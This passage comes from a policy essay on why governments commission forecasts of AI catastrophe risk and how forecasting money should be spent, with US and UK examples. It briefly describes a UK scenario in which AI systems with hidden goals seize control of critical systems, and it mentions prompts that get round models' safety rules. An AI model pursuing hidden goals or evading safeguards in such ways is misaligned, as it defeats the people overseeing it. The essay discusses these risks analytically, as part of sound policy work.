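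The department's own interests are harder to judge. The Act gave it no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. Officials who can't act on a high estimate are safer without one, so "deeply uncertain" is a comfortable answer for them. But RAND's researchers had scientific reasons for that answer, and nothing in their explanation suggests that officials asked for it.

The proviso is evidence against comfort as Congress's motive, because legislators who mainly wanted relief from unknown odds would not have let the experts omit the worst ones. Legitimacy fits better, since an expert assessment makes a catastrophe strategy look less eccentric, and Congress required explanations that lay readers could follow. A wish to know what might go wrong fits almost as well, and the text of the Act isn't enough to tell the two motives apart.

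### A committee to prepare the Pentagon

Three years later, Congress put a narrower question to the Defense Department, which had far more power to act on the answer. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its members include the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the deputy chiefs of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief financial officer. They must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models and related technology over several time horizons, and study what America's adversaries might do with AI.

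The idea came from U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), a bill Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025 that would have focused the committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* cites IBM's definition of AGI as a hypothetical stage at which an AI system can match or exceed human abilities across any task. The final law has a broader name but still covers AGI. It doesn't require an estimate of the probability that AGI will arrive by a given date or cause harm.

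On paper, this commission has the best claim of the three to improving decisions. The committee must write a strategy with "measurable goals to support Department-level decision making on resourcing, programming and budgeting". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) likewise lists identifying resource needs among the committee's main tasks. Congress specified the kind of decision the work should support and put the people who make it on the committee, though it didn't name a threshold.

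The due date of the committee's report is less helpful. It is 31 January 2027, one day before the president's next budget request is due by law. The Pentagon spends much of the preceding year preparing its share, so a finding that first appeared in the report would come too late to change the request. Members also help write the budget, so they could use what they learned before the report is finished, and Congress could still use the report when it amends the request later in the year.

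At least one senator wanted the committee's assessments to "directly inform" the Pentagon's strategy, investments and tactics. In March 2026, Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). His questions were mostly about China: how far behind its AI systems are, whether American officials could predict their abilities before release, and what power use or chip shipments might reveal a secret data centre. He didn't ask for the probability of a catastrophe. Officials could act on the answers to many of his questions, and could check some of those answers against later events.

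### Whether the committee is doing anything

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found that as of 30 June no public material showed whether it existed or had met, though they note that the Pentagon doesn't have to announce either. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires only quarterly meetings, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. They worry that busy members will send subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. They think such committees sometimes serve more to send Congress a signal than to get anything done.

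The silence is weak evidence that this has happened. Suppose a hard-working committee had a 40% chance of leaving some public trace by the end of June, and a committee that existed mainly on paper had a 20% chance. An observer who thought the two equally likely and then saw no trace should lower the chance that the committee was hard-working only from 50% to 43%. These percentages are invented, and the true difference may be even smaller because much of the Pentagon's serious planning is secret.

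*Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), submitted to a House subcommittee in May, adds a little evidence. Stanley is the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, so the law gives him a seat on the committee. He described seven new AI projects, a platform for AI tools with over 1.2 million users, and the use of AI to select targets in a current war. He did not mention the committee, although its legal deadline had passed six weeks earlier and the legislators he was addressing might have asked about it.

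The AI strategy the Pentagon had already adopted is more revealing. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, set it out in a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, three weeks after the law passed and twelve weeks before the deadline for setting up the committee. Basumallik and colleagues quote the memorandum's slogan "speed wins" and its judgement that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't quite do what people intend. How to balance speed against that danger is close to the main question Congress had given the committee.

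The order of events is what one would expect if the Pentagon's leaders saw the committee as a duty to Congress rather than a source of advice they needed. Stanley called the January strategy a "clear, executable, department-wide plan", which gives no sign that he was waiting for a better one. A strategy can change, though, and a department at war could hardly stop using AI until a committee reported.

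Section 1535 could also be used to delay new rules. It couldn't be used to hold up adoption, because it doesn't stop the Pentagon from buying or using AI systems while the committee works. Under another section of the same act, a separate team has until June 2027 to write a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. An official who would rather not have new guardrails could point to both groups and say that the work was under way.

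Some legislators didn't want to wait for the committee's report. In June, seven months before it was due, the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment that would have the Pentagon maintain activities to prepare for the national security implications of AGI.

Even if the report arrives on time, that may not settle much. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told an audience that AI could reduce the time needed to draft an annual report to Congress from 200 hours of staff time to five hours. He wasn't talking about this committee, but his remark shows how little effort a punctual report may now take. A thin report wouldn't prove bad faith either, because people who want to do a job well may not have the staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that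 has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026.

The report's content will be better evidence of its purpose. If it lists programmes that should grow with fast AI progress and shrink without it, the committee probably wrote it for people who allocate money. A survey of trends followed by a promise of further study would fit a desire for legitimacy or delay. The committee will have eleven months left after the report before it expires at the end of 2027, and whether anyone asks it to update its forecasts in that time will also be evidence.

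### Scenarios with no odds attached

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five possible futures but does not estimate their likelihoods, which it calls "outside the scope" of the work. The office, which advises ministers on science, worked with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry. The scenarios assume no intervention by the British government, so that a department can add its own policy and see what would change.

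The method comes from the office's first set of scenarios, which it developed in 2023 with over 70 experts. They chose five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how well countries would cooperate, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the ones that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote the stories.

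In the two mildest scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows down, though in Open Frontier criminals and hostile states widely use cheap, freely available models. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most tasks a remote worker could, but the effects on jobs differ greatly between the two scenarios. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, safety is neglected in a race between the United States and China, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems.

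It makes sense for experts to vote for diversity rather than likelihood if the purpose is to find weaknesses in a policy, since five similar futures would test very little. But a department then can't treat the five as a fair sample of what might happen.

The office does make some forecasts, though in words. It lists among its key findings that AI systems will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030 and that a few companies are "expected" to go on dominating the most advanced AI. The only likelihoods it declines to judge are those of whole scenarios, which matter most to a minister deciding how much to spend on preventing the worst one.

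The safeguard example shows when this is a problem. Suppose the risk of the $100 billion loss is 9% in Open Frontier and Take-Off, where security is weak, and 1% in the other three scenarios. The $20 million safeguard is worth buying in all five scenarios, but the $2 billion one is worth buying only in those two. To decide whether to buy the $2 billion safeguard, the department needs to know how likely those two scenarios are, which the scenarios themselves don't show.

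A team with no likelihoods may treat all five scenarios as equally likely, perhaps without noticing. That gives an average risk of 4.2%, just above the 4% threshold, so the department buys the $2 billion safeguard. With one more safe scenario in the set, the average would be 3.7% and the department wouldn't buy it. The percentages are invented, and the office never suggests weighting the scenarios equally. But the people who choose the scenarios can influence an expensive decision without stating a probability. For the 2026 edition, the office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That aim is reasonable, but the addition could influence a decision in this way.

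Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* makes a related criticism of scenario work. It describes how policymakers have moved from asking how probable an outcome is to imagining unexpected outcomes and concentrating on their impact. It accepts that this "possibilistic thinking" avoids some of the errors people make with probabilities, but warns that it has biases of its own.

Take-Off's detail is one likely source of bias. The scenario requires rapid progress, American control of the best systems, China close behind, neglect of safety, and AI with hidden goals and real power. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 17%. Every added detail makes a story less probable, but the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that it can make the story seem more probable. A minister may therefore remember Take-Off as more likely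 than the vaguer statement that AI could get out of control, even though that statement covers Take-Off and many other possibilities.

Willis and colleagues defend storylines partly by arguing that people think about risk in terms of events, not probabilities. That is true, but it is also why a vivid scenario can mislead. The defence works best when the reader uses the story to find and fix a weak point, such as a hospital that can't operate without one AI supplier, and works badly when the reader has to decide how much to pay.

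### Looking for a policy that changed

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used the first set of scenarios to test policies, and that the scenarios are "in regular demand". This is the only one of the three commissions reported to have been used by the people it was meant for. The office makes these claims in its foreword, summary and introduction, but doesn't name there a policy that changed or a department that changed one.

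This doesn't show that the scenarios had no effect, because a policy that holds up in all five futures should stay as it is. But departments don't pay for the scenarios, so regular demand shows only that officials find them worth some of their time, and the office that reports this demand also produces the scenarios. Comparing even one policy before and after it was tested would give much better evidence.

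The office says it wants the scenarios to be a "shared baseline" for thinking across government. Like the general's weather forecasts, the scenarios could keep plans consistent even if no scenario is accurate. A health department that plans for Slow Burn while the Treasury plans for Take-Off will waste money, whichever scenario turns out to be right. A shared baseline also gives civil servants a respectable source to cite when they draft a policy, which is a small example of the legitimacy motive.

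Comfort may also be a motive. Brookings describes futurists as providing scenarios "to ameliorate uncertainty", and five named futures are less unsettling than an unknown number of possibilities. But the office seems to have tried to make its readers less comfortable, since it wanted scenarios that would challenge their assumptions.

The evidence on protection from blame is mixed. The office's key findings include a warning that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". That will be awkward for any minister who does nothing if serious harm follows. But the warning gives no probability or timeframe, and the office printed "This is not a statement of policy" near the top. A minister can cite the warning as proof of foresight, and a critic would struggle to show which decision it should have changed.

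### The three side by side

| Test | 2022 Act | Section 1535 | AI Scenarios 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice named beforehand | A response strategy, whatever the estimates | Budgets and other resources | None; departments bring their own |
| Threshold for action | None | None | None |
| Likelihood of AI catastrophe | Wanted if feasible; RAND's summary has no figure | Not requested | Outside the scope |
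| Timing | One year, then every ten | One day before the budget request is due | No decision date; new edition after three years |
| Readers | Four congressional committees | Congress and the public, with an optional secret annex | Anyone |
| Later scoring | Not required | Not required | Impossible for whole scenarios without likelihoods |
| Motives that fit best | Legitimacy, or a general wish to know | Decision value for Congress; legitimacy for the Pentagon | Coordination and legitimacy; decision value unproven |

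Only Congress, in 2022, asked for a likelihood, and it accepted in advance that experts might not be able to give one for AI. If officials had mainly wanted the comfort of a number, they would probably have pressed harder for one. People who want to avoid blame prefer a careful procedure to a number, but so do scientists who think any number would be misleading. All three commissions fit both explanations, and more commissions of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

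The missing thresholds are only slightly more informative. The State Department bureau that asked about coca spraying also had none, even though the forecast could have changed its spending. The Section 1535 group is the closest to that case, because its members control substantial funds. The British scenarios can't be expected to do as much, because their writers control no policy and can only hope that someone else will use them.

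Delay is the least supported explanation for each of the three commissions. Neither Congress nor the British government put a decision on hold until the work was finished, and Congress ordered its catastrophe strategy in the same law as the assessment. But as with acid rain, opponents of a policy can still use a study as a reason to wait. The undated FEMA annex and the Pentagon's unfinished rules leave room for that kind of delay.

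In both American cases, the people who asked for the work were not the people who had to produce it, and the two groups probably had different motives. When the Deputy Secretary submits the committee's report, a member of Congress could ask the Pentagon directly what it would have bought, or stopped buying, if the forecasts had pointed the other way.

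## Where forecasting effort should go under each motive

How best to spend a forecasting budget depends on what officials want from it. A minister who has to choose a policy needs different research from one who has to convince Parliament that the choice was careful, and an official who is stalling may need none. The advice below comes mainly from reasoning about how each motive works, because hardly anyone has compared the results of different kinds of commissioned research.

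### Decisions: what a policy would change

Officials who want to make better decisions should spend most of their forecasting money on conditional forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the yearly chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

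The experts also judged two safeguards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. One would require companies to keep the most capable models closed and protect them against prompts that get round their safety rules. The other would require makers of synthetic genetic material in major economies to screen customers and orders. The experts expected the two together to bring the risk back close to its starting level. If that holds for the 1.5% figure, the safeguards would remove up to four-fifths of the risk. A ministry could put that share directly into the threshold formula.

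Conditional forecasts need careful wording. Suppose officials ask how likely the $100 billion loss is if the government adopts the safeguard, and how likely it is if the government doesn't. The forecaster sees a 25% chance that the risk without the safeguard is 9% and a 75% chance that it is 1%. She knows that the safeguard would halve the risk in either case. She also expects the government to adopt it 80% of the time if the risk is 9%, but only 10% of the time if the risk is 1%. Her answers are then 3.4% if the government adopts the safeguard and 1.6% if it doesn't. The safeguard seems to double the risk because the government is much more likely to adopt it when the risk is high. Officials can avoid this problem by asking what the risk would be if a lottery decided whether to impose the safeguard.

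Another approach is to ask experts to compare policies directly. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study that RAND ran in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 experts based in the United States judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measure that might encourage developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They thought the most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors came last. The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and their doubts about feasibility grew with each round. They also thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

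RAND chose a useful subject, but a decision-maker would struggle to use the answers. The summary doesn't estimate how much risk any measure would remove. A low rating for mandatory audits could mean that audits wouldn't find much, or that Congress would never require them. A legislator deciding how to vote needs to know whether audits work, and that vote helps determine whether they become law.

Judgements of feasibility also go out of date quickly. RAND published the study in March 2026, more than a year after the experts gave their answers and six months after California passed its own AI law. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos. According to *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026), the announcement prompted even fairly laissez-faire people in the federal government to start considering a system of approval before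 release. A forecast of what each measure would achieve would probably have stayed valid longer than a judgement of what politicians would accept.

Officials with a choice to make should stop paying for probabilities that ignore policy, and for any report due after the choice.

### A budget for one study

Suppose a department can afford only one of three studies, each of which costs $3 million and would give a perfectly accurate answer. The department is again considering the $2 billion safeguard and still thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the risk is 9% rather than 1%. It is now also unsure how well the safeguard works, with even odds that it removes 90% of the risk or only 10%. On average the safeguard still removes half the risk, so without a study the department turns it down.

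One study would measure the risk but take so long that a third of the safeguard's benefit would be lost. The study is worth $250 million, according to the earlier calculation of the cost of waiting.

Another study would test the safeguard and finish before the decision. If the study finds that the safeguard removes 90% of an average risk of 3%, buying it reduces the expected loss by $2.7 billion, so the department buys it and gains a net $700 million. The chance of that result is even, so the test is worth $350 million.

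The last study concerns a different AI danger, which worries the public more. The risk is either 1% or 31%, and the possible loss is again $100 billion. But a $20 million safeguard would halve this risk, and the department will buy it whatever the study finds.

| Study | Uncertainty about a risk that it removes | Decision value |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the danger that worries the public | 30 percentage points | 0 |
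| Size of the risk behind the $2 billion choice | 8 percentage points | $250 million |
| How well the $2 billion safeguard works | None | $350 million |

An official who wants reassurance would rank the studies in the opposite order from one who wants to make a good decision. For the second official, the safeguard test is the best use of resources, even though it leaves everyone as unsure about the danger as before.

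The order depends partly on timing. If waiting removed less than about a quarter of the safeguard's benefit, the study of the $2 billion risk would be worth more than the test. Doing both would be worth $425 million, only $75 million more than the test alone, because a department that knows its safeguard works would buy it even without measuring the risk. But $75 million is 25 times the price of a study, so a department facing choices this large should ask for a bigger budget before it debates the order.

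### Comfort: narrow the range only where it matters

Officials who dislike unknown odds will want experts' estimates to converge. Funding work to narrow the disagreement makes sense only if some estimates are above the threshold for action and others are below it, since otherwise the disagreement doesn't affect the choice.

Making estimates converge is hard, even with funding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between worried and sceptical participants, the two groups' estimates were 20% and 0.12%. One of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of that gap, or one percentage point. Better questions may help, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for finding them. Experts draw a branching diagram of the events that would most change their estimate, and forecasters then work on those events.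 A government could fund this work before another survey.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts on how to model catastrophic misuse of AI and some kinds of loss of control. The participants pointed out that a model covers only some of the ways things could go wrong, so its total may be a lower bound. A lower bound of 5% is enough to justify buying the $2 billion safeguard, but a lower bound of 1% leaves the choice open, because the missing scenarios could raise the risk above the 4% threshold. A minister who reads the 1% as a best guess will be more reassured than the evidence justifies.

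Where evidence can't narrow the range of estimates, officials should publish the range with each expert's figure and reasons, and stop hiring new panels in the hope that the next one will agree. Easing an official's anxiety isn't enough reason to spend public money on another forecast.

### Authority, blame and delay

A government that wants legitimacy should pay for a few broad assessments and share them with other governments. It already has the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, so a third general review would add little authority. A short national annex that applies their findings to one of the government's own decisions would be cheaper and more useful.

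More of the money should go to the process behind such an assessment than to the headline figure. Some of the workshop's participants liked the idea of an AI body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which draws on many independently built climate models. But they noted that the IPCC works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. AI companies would have similar reasons to press for low estimates. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluators, and the participants agreed that an organisation shouldn't sell services to a developer and later audit it. They also favoured sharing a model's general findings widely but giving its detailed scenarios, parameters and structure only to trusted technical bodies.

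Fear of blame can be useful because it gives officials a reason to keep dated records of the experts' estimates and assumptions and of their own decisions. Jackson and colleagues suggest tracking the evidence behind every assumption in a risk model. Analysts could then revise the model after an important change, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, instead of waiting for the next annual review.

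Officials can also agree in advance how they will respond to a given estimate. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes automated forecasters with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI lab. They would estimate the chance of specific dangerous events over the next one to twelve months, and regulators would act on the forecasts instead of waiting for a test or an accident to reveal the danger. It is hard to accuse officials of panic or favouritism when they follow a rule that was written before anyone knew which company it would affect.

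The computing for this plan would probably cost little. Persuading the labs to open their files would be much harder, and a system that can read all their secrets would attract spies. A lab might also leave worrying ideas out of its notes. False alarms would add up too. If each weekly forecast had a 1% chance of wrongly crossing the trigger, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 41%. The first response should therefore be something less disruptive than a ban, such as an inspection, with a ban only if the inspectors confirm the danger.

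More money for forecasting rarely helps when policymakers want a study in order to delay a decision. A study that might serve that purpose should have a deadline and a default action that takes effect if the report is late. The default should be the outcome less welcome to whoever controls the timetable. If that is a minister reluctant to adopt a safeguard, a temporary version of the safeguard should start on the due date. If it is an agency that favours its own programme and could hold back a sceptical report, the programme should pause instead. Forecasters should decline the study if officials refuse any deadline or default.

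### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Some researchers want to tie estimates to a use from the start. Carpenter and colleagues, for example, want the government to write a detailed scenario of an AI disaster each year and ask insurers what it would cost. The US Treasury already does this for terrorist attacks under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001 to share extreme losses between insurers and the government.

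In the exercise's 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres at given coordinates in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The insurers estimate the total losses and how much they and the government would each have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. More than 700 companies took part in 2017, by one estimate, compared with 57 in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. An outside organisation combines the answers so that the Treasury doesn't see individual companies' figures.

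The insurers estimate the size of the loss but not its likelihood. The size is still useful because it helps to set the action threshold. The insurers put the losses from one attack on nuclear power plants at over $240 billion. If the AI disaster in the safeguard example would cost that much instead of $100 billion, the threshold would fall from 4% to about 1.7%. A government that put the risk at 3% would then buy the safeguard without having changed its risk estimate.

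The terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. That excludes insurers' own work, which would add another $7 million if 700 companies each spent $10,000 on their answers. The total would still be a tiny fraction of what most safeguards cost.

The loss estimates could be badly wrong, though. Insurers know what a burnt building costs, but an AI disaster might spread across countries and set off further disasters, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. It might also cause many deaths and political upheavals that no insurance policy covers. The insurers don't have to sell cover at the prices their answers imply, and those who want the government to share more of their risk may have a reason to estimate high.

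Experience with cyberattacks suggests other difficulties. In a comment to the US Treasury, the think tank FDD (2026) notes that Congress designed the terrorism programme to restore cover that insurers had stopped selling. Cyber insurers do sell cover, but many of their customers could claim at once. AI seems to have both problems. EconoFact cites a report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits, and a fault in one popular model could hit thousands of businesses on the same day.

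*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes starting with a federal database of AI incidents. This would be the cheapest of its four recommendations, and the other three depend on it, because insurers now lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. If money is short, the database should probably come before the hypothetical disaster scenarios. But it can't replace them, since it would record only incidents that have already happened.

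### Keeping the storytellers away from the odds

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) extends the insurance idea to likelihoods. An agency would write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe and pass it to a separate group of underwriters, whose job is to price risks. The underwriters would estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost, taking any real incidents into account. The agency would combine these estimates with earlier ones, publish them with the story, and start again with a new story.

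It matters that different people write a disaster scenario and estimate its probability, because a team that has spent weeks on a scenario may start to find it believable. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can judge even a vivid story nearly impossible without undermining their own work. The British government's Take-Off scenario would be a good test of this arrangement.

A simple calculation supports the process. A hypothetical attack with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion loss adds $1 billion a year to expected losses. An analyst with a one-in-five chance of thinking of that attack will leave out $800 million of this on average. People who consider only past disasters will therefore underestimate the total expected loss across many possible attacks.

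But the model measures this error against the estimate that the process itself produces. If the underwriters exaggerate, an analyst who never imagined the attack may be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues assume that random errors in the underwriters' loss figures average out to zero, but no real catastrophe exists to check the figures against. They also consider the case in which a regulator restricts AI because the storytellers and the underwriters are both too anxious. That is most likely in the early rounds, when few other estimates can dilute an exaggerated one, so a government should not base a ban on the first round or two.

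*Dark Speculation* gives each round a writing cost and an underwriting cost, both as symbols rather than dollar figures. The agency should run another round only if the better estimates, new ideas for preventing harm and extra flexibility are together worth more than the two costs combined. The terrorism programme's $4 million to $7 million a year is the closest guide to the dollar cost, although its insurers don't have to estimate likelihoods.

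### Building models of how harm happens

The workshop's agenda is broader and less ready to use. Jackson and colleagues want models that trace each step from an AI system's abilities to real damage. For a cyberattack, a model might cover how many people attempt it, how often they try, whether each stage succeeds and how much harm follows. Analysts would estimate each of these first without AI and then with it. This research would have an immediate use because the European Union's code of practice for AI companies already calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it.

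Such models can easily go wrong when steps depend on one another. Suppose an attack has five stages and an AI system has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing the attack is about 3% if the stages are independent, but 50% if the same skill decides all five. Most current models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues doubt because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But estimating the links takes work, because five quantities form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten quantities form 45.

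The agenda includes no cost estimate. The largest expense would probably be experts' time, since few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and interviewing them properly is slow. Researchers can check parts of a risk model, though not the whole, because the catastrophes it covers haven't happened. For example, they can run trials of whether novice hackers succeed more often with an AI system's help, and compare the results with the model's figures. Public money should fund these trials before more elaborate models.

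Workshop participants also expected governments to need several models. A model that shows whether a risk has crossed a threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard works best. Two models might also give different estimates of the yearly damage but rank three safeguards in the same order. The ranking is enough for a minister who has already decided to buy one of the safeguards, but not for a minister still deciding whether to buy any.

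### When the number is nearly free

Until recently, a government that wanted a good forecast had to pay people to make it. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard that AI models update every week. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

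On 10 September 2026, the four models' median estimate was a 0.47% chance that AI will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by 2050. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's human experts had given 0.3% and 2% on a similar question.

AI models now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In July 2026, one matched superforecasters on the Institute's own benchmark. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. But these contests use questions whose answers are known soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to AI forecasters too, since a good record on such questions doesn't prove that a forecaster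 can estimate the odds of a catastrophe in 2050.

It is also unclear how well AI models make conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the remaining challenges. The dashboard already includes some about AI progress. On the condition that AI advances faster over six months than each model had forecast, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. The Institute has also published preliminary forecasts conditional on policies. If later tests show that these are reliable, a ministry could compare fifty versions of a safeguard in an afternoon.

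Once officials can get a probability for almost nothing, those who still pay for one must also want something else, often authority. A minister can't easily justify a $2 billion safeguard to Parliament by citing four chatbots. Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to trust human experts more, even where AI models forecast as well or better. They also think it is circular to ask AI models to judge the risks of AI. All four models on the dashboard at its launch came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so critics could object that the companies' own products were being used to estimate the danger from those companies.

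Officials may also pay for an explanation. A minister who sees estimates of 1.5% and 7.5% needs to know which assumption separates them and whether the safeguard would affect it. A good adviser can explain this and notice when the minister has asked the wrong question. That is much more useful than a more precise estimate, so governments should move money from producing probabilities to explaining them.

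Some officials commission studies to delay a decision. An official who orders a two-year study of a probability when a rough estimate is already available should be able to say what the study will add, such as a panel that the opposition will accept or a test of whether the safeguard works. If the official can't name anything, they probably want the delay.

Like the UN panel's report, free estimates also make it harder to avoid a warning. Critics can look up what the dashboard showed on the day of the decision. That should make careful officials more willing to ask for a proper assessment, if only to explain why they disagreed with the machines' estimates.

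### Commissioning when nobody knows the motive

A treasury or parliamentary committee that approves commissions for risk estimates usually can't tell why officials want them, but it can still insist on a procedure that produces something useful in most cases.

1. Before seeing an estimate, the official writes down the choice, the options, and what they would do after a low, medium or high answer. An auditor keeps the note.
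2. The official checks existing estimates, including automated ones, and pays only for what they lack.
3. The contract includes a delivery date before the choice and a default action in case the report is late.
4. Someone other than the official picks the experts, who publish their separate estimates and reasons, with a secret annex where necessary.
5. Within 60 days of the report, the official explains in public what they will do, and the auditor compares this with the note.

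An official who wants to choose well spends perhaps a day on this procedure and gets a report on time. One who wants authority still gets it, but has to accept experts who might disagree. One who fears blame gets a record that protects them if they follow the evidence. Anyone seeking comfort can look at the free estimates, and anyone seeking delay gets a fixed date. The procedure doesn't require a numerical threshold, because the State Department bureau that asked about coca spraying had a real use for the forecast without one. If a decision is secret, the explanation could go to a parliamentary committee instead of the public.

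The procedure has two drawbacks. A note written in advance can embarrass an official who changes their mind for good reasons, so the auditor should ask for an explanation rather than treat every difference as a failure. Some officials, especially those who can't act on a high estimate, will avoid commissioning one. In those cases, the committee could order the estimate itself.

A more serious objection is that the procedure would deter useful exploratory work. The Government Office for Science's scenarios would fail at the first step because they name no choice and have no decision date, yet departments have used the earlier set to stress-test their policies. Officials who have to name a choice first will study the risks that already have a policy attached. They can't name a decision about a danger nobody has imagined, and the purpose of *Dark Speculation* is to look for such dangers.

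This objection is right, and the best answer is a separate fund for exploration, perhaps a fifth of the forecasting budget. Each project would need an end date and a sentence on what the researchers hope to discover, but no named choice or default action. Officials would not be allowed to cite an unfinished project as a reason for delay. Some stalling would still happen, but the limit on the fund would keep departments from labelling every study exploratory. When a project revealed a danger that required a decision, the department would commission the next estimate under the full procedure.
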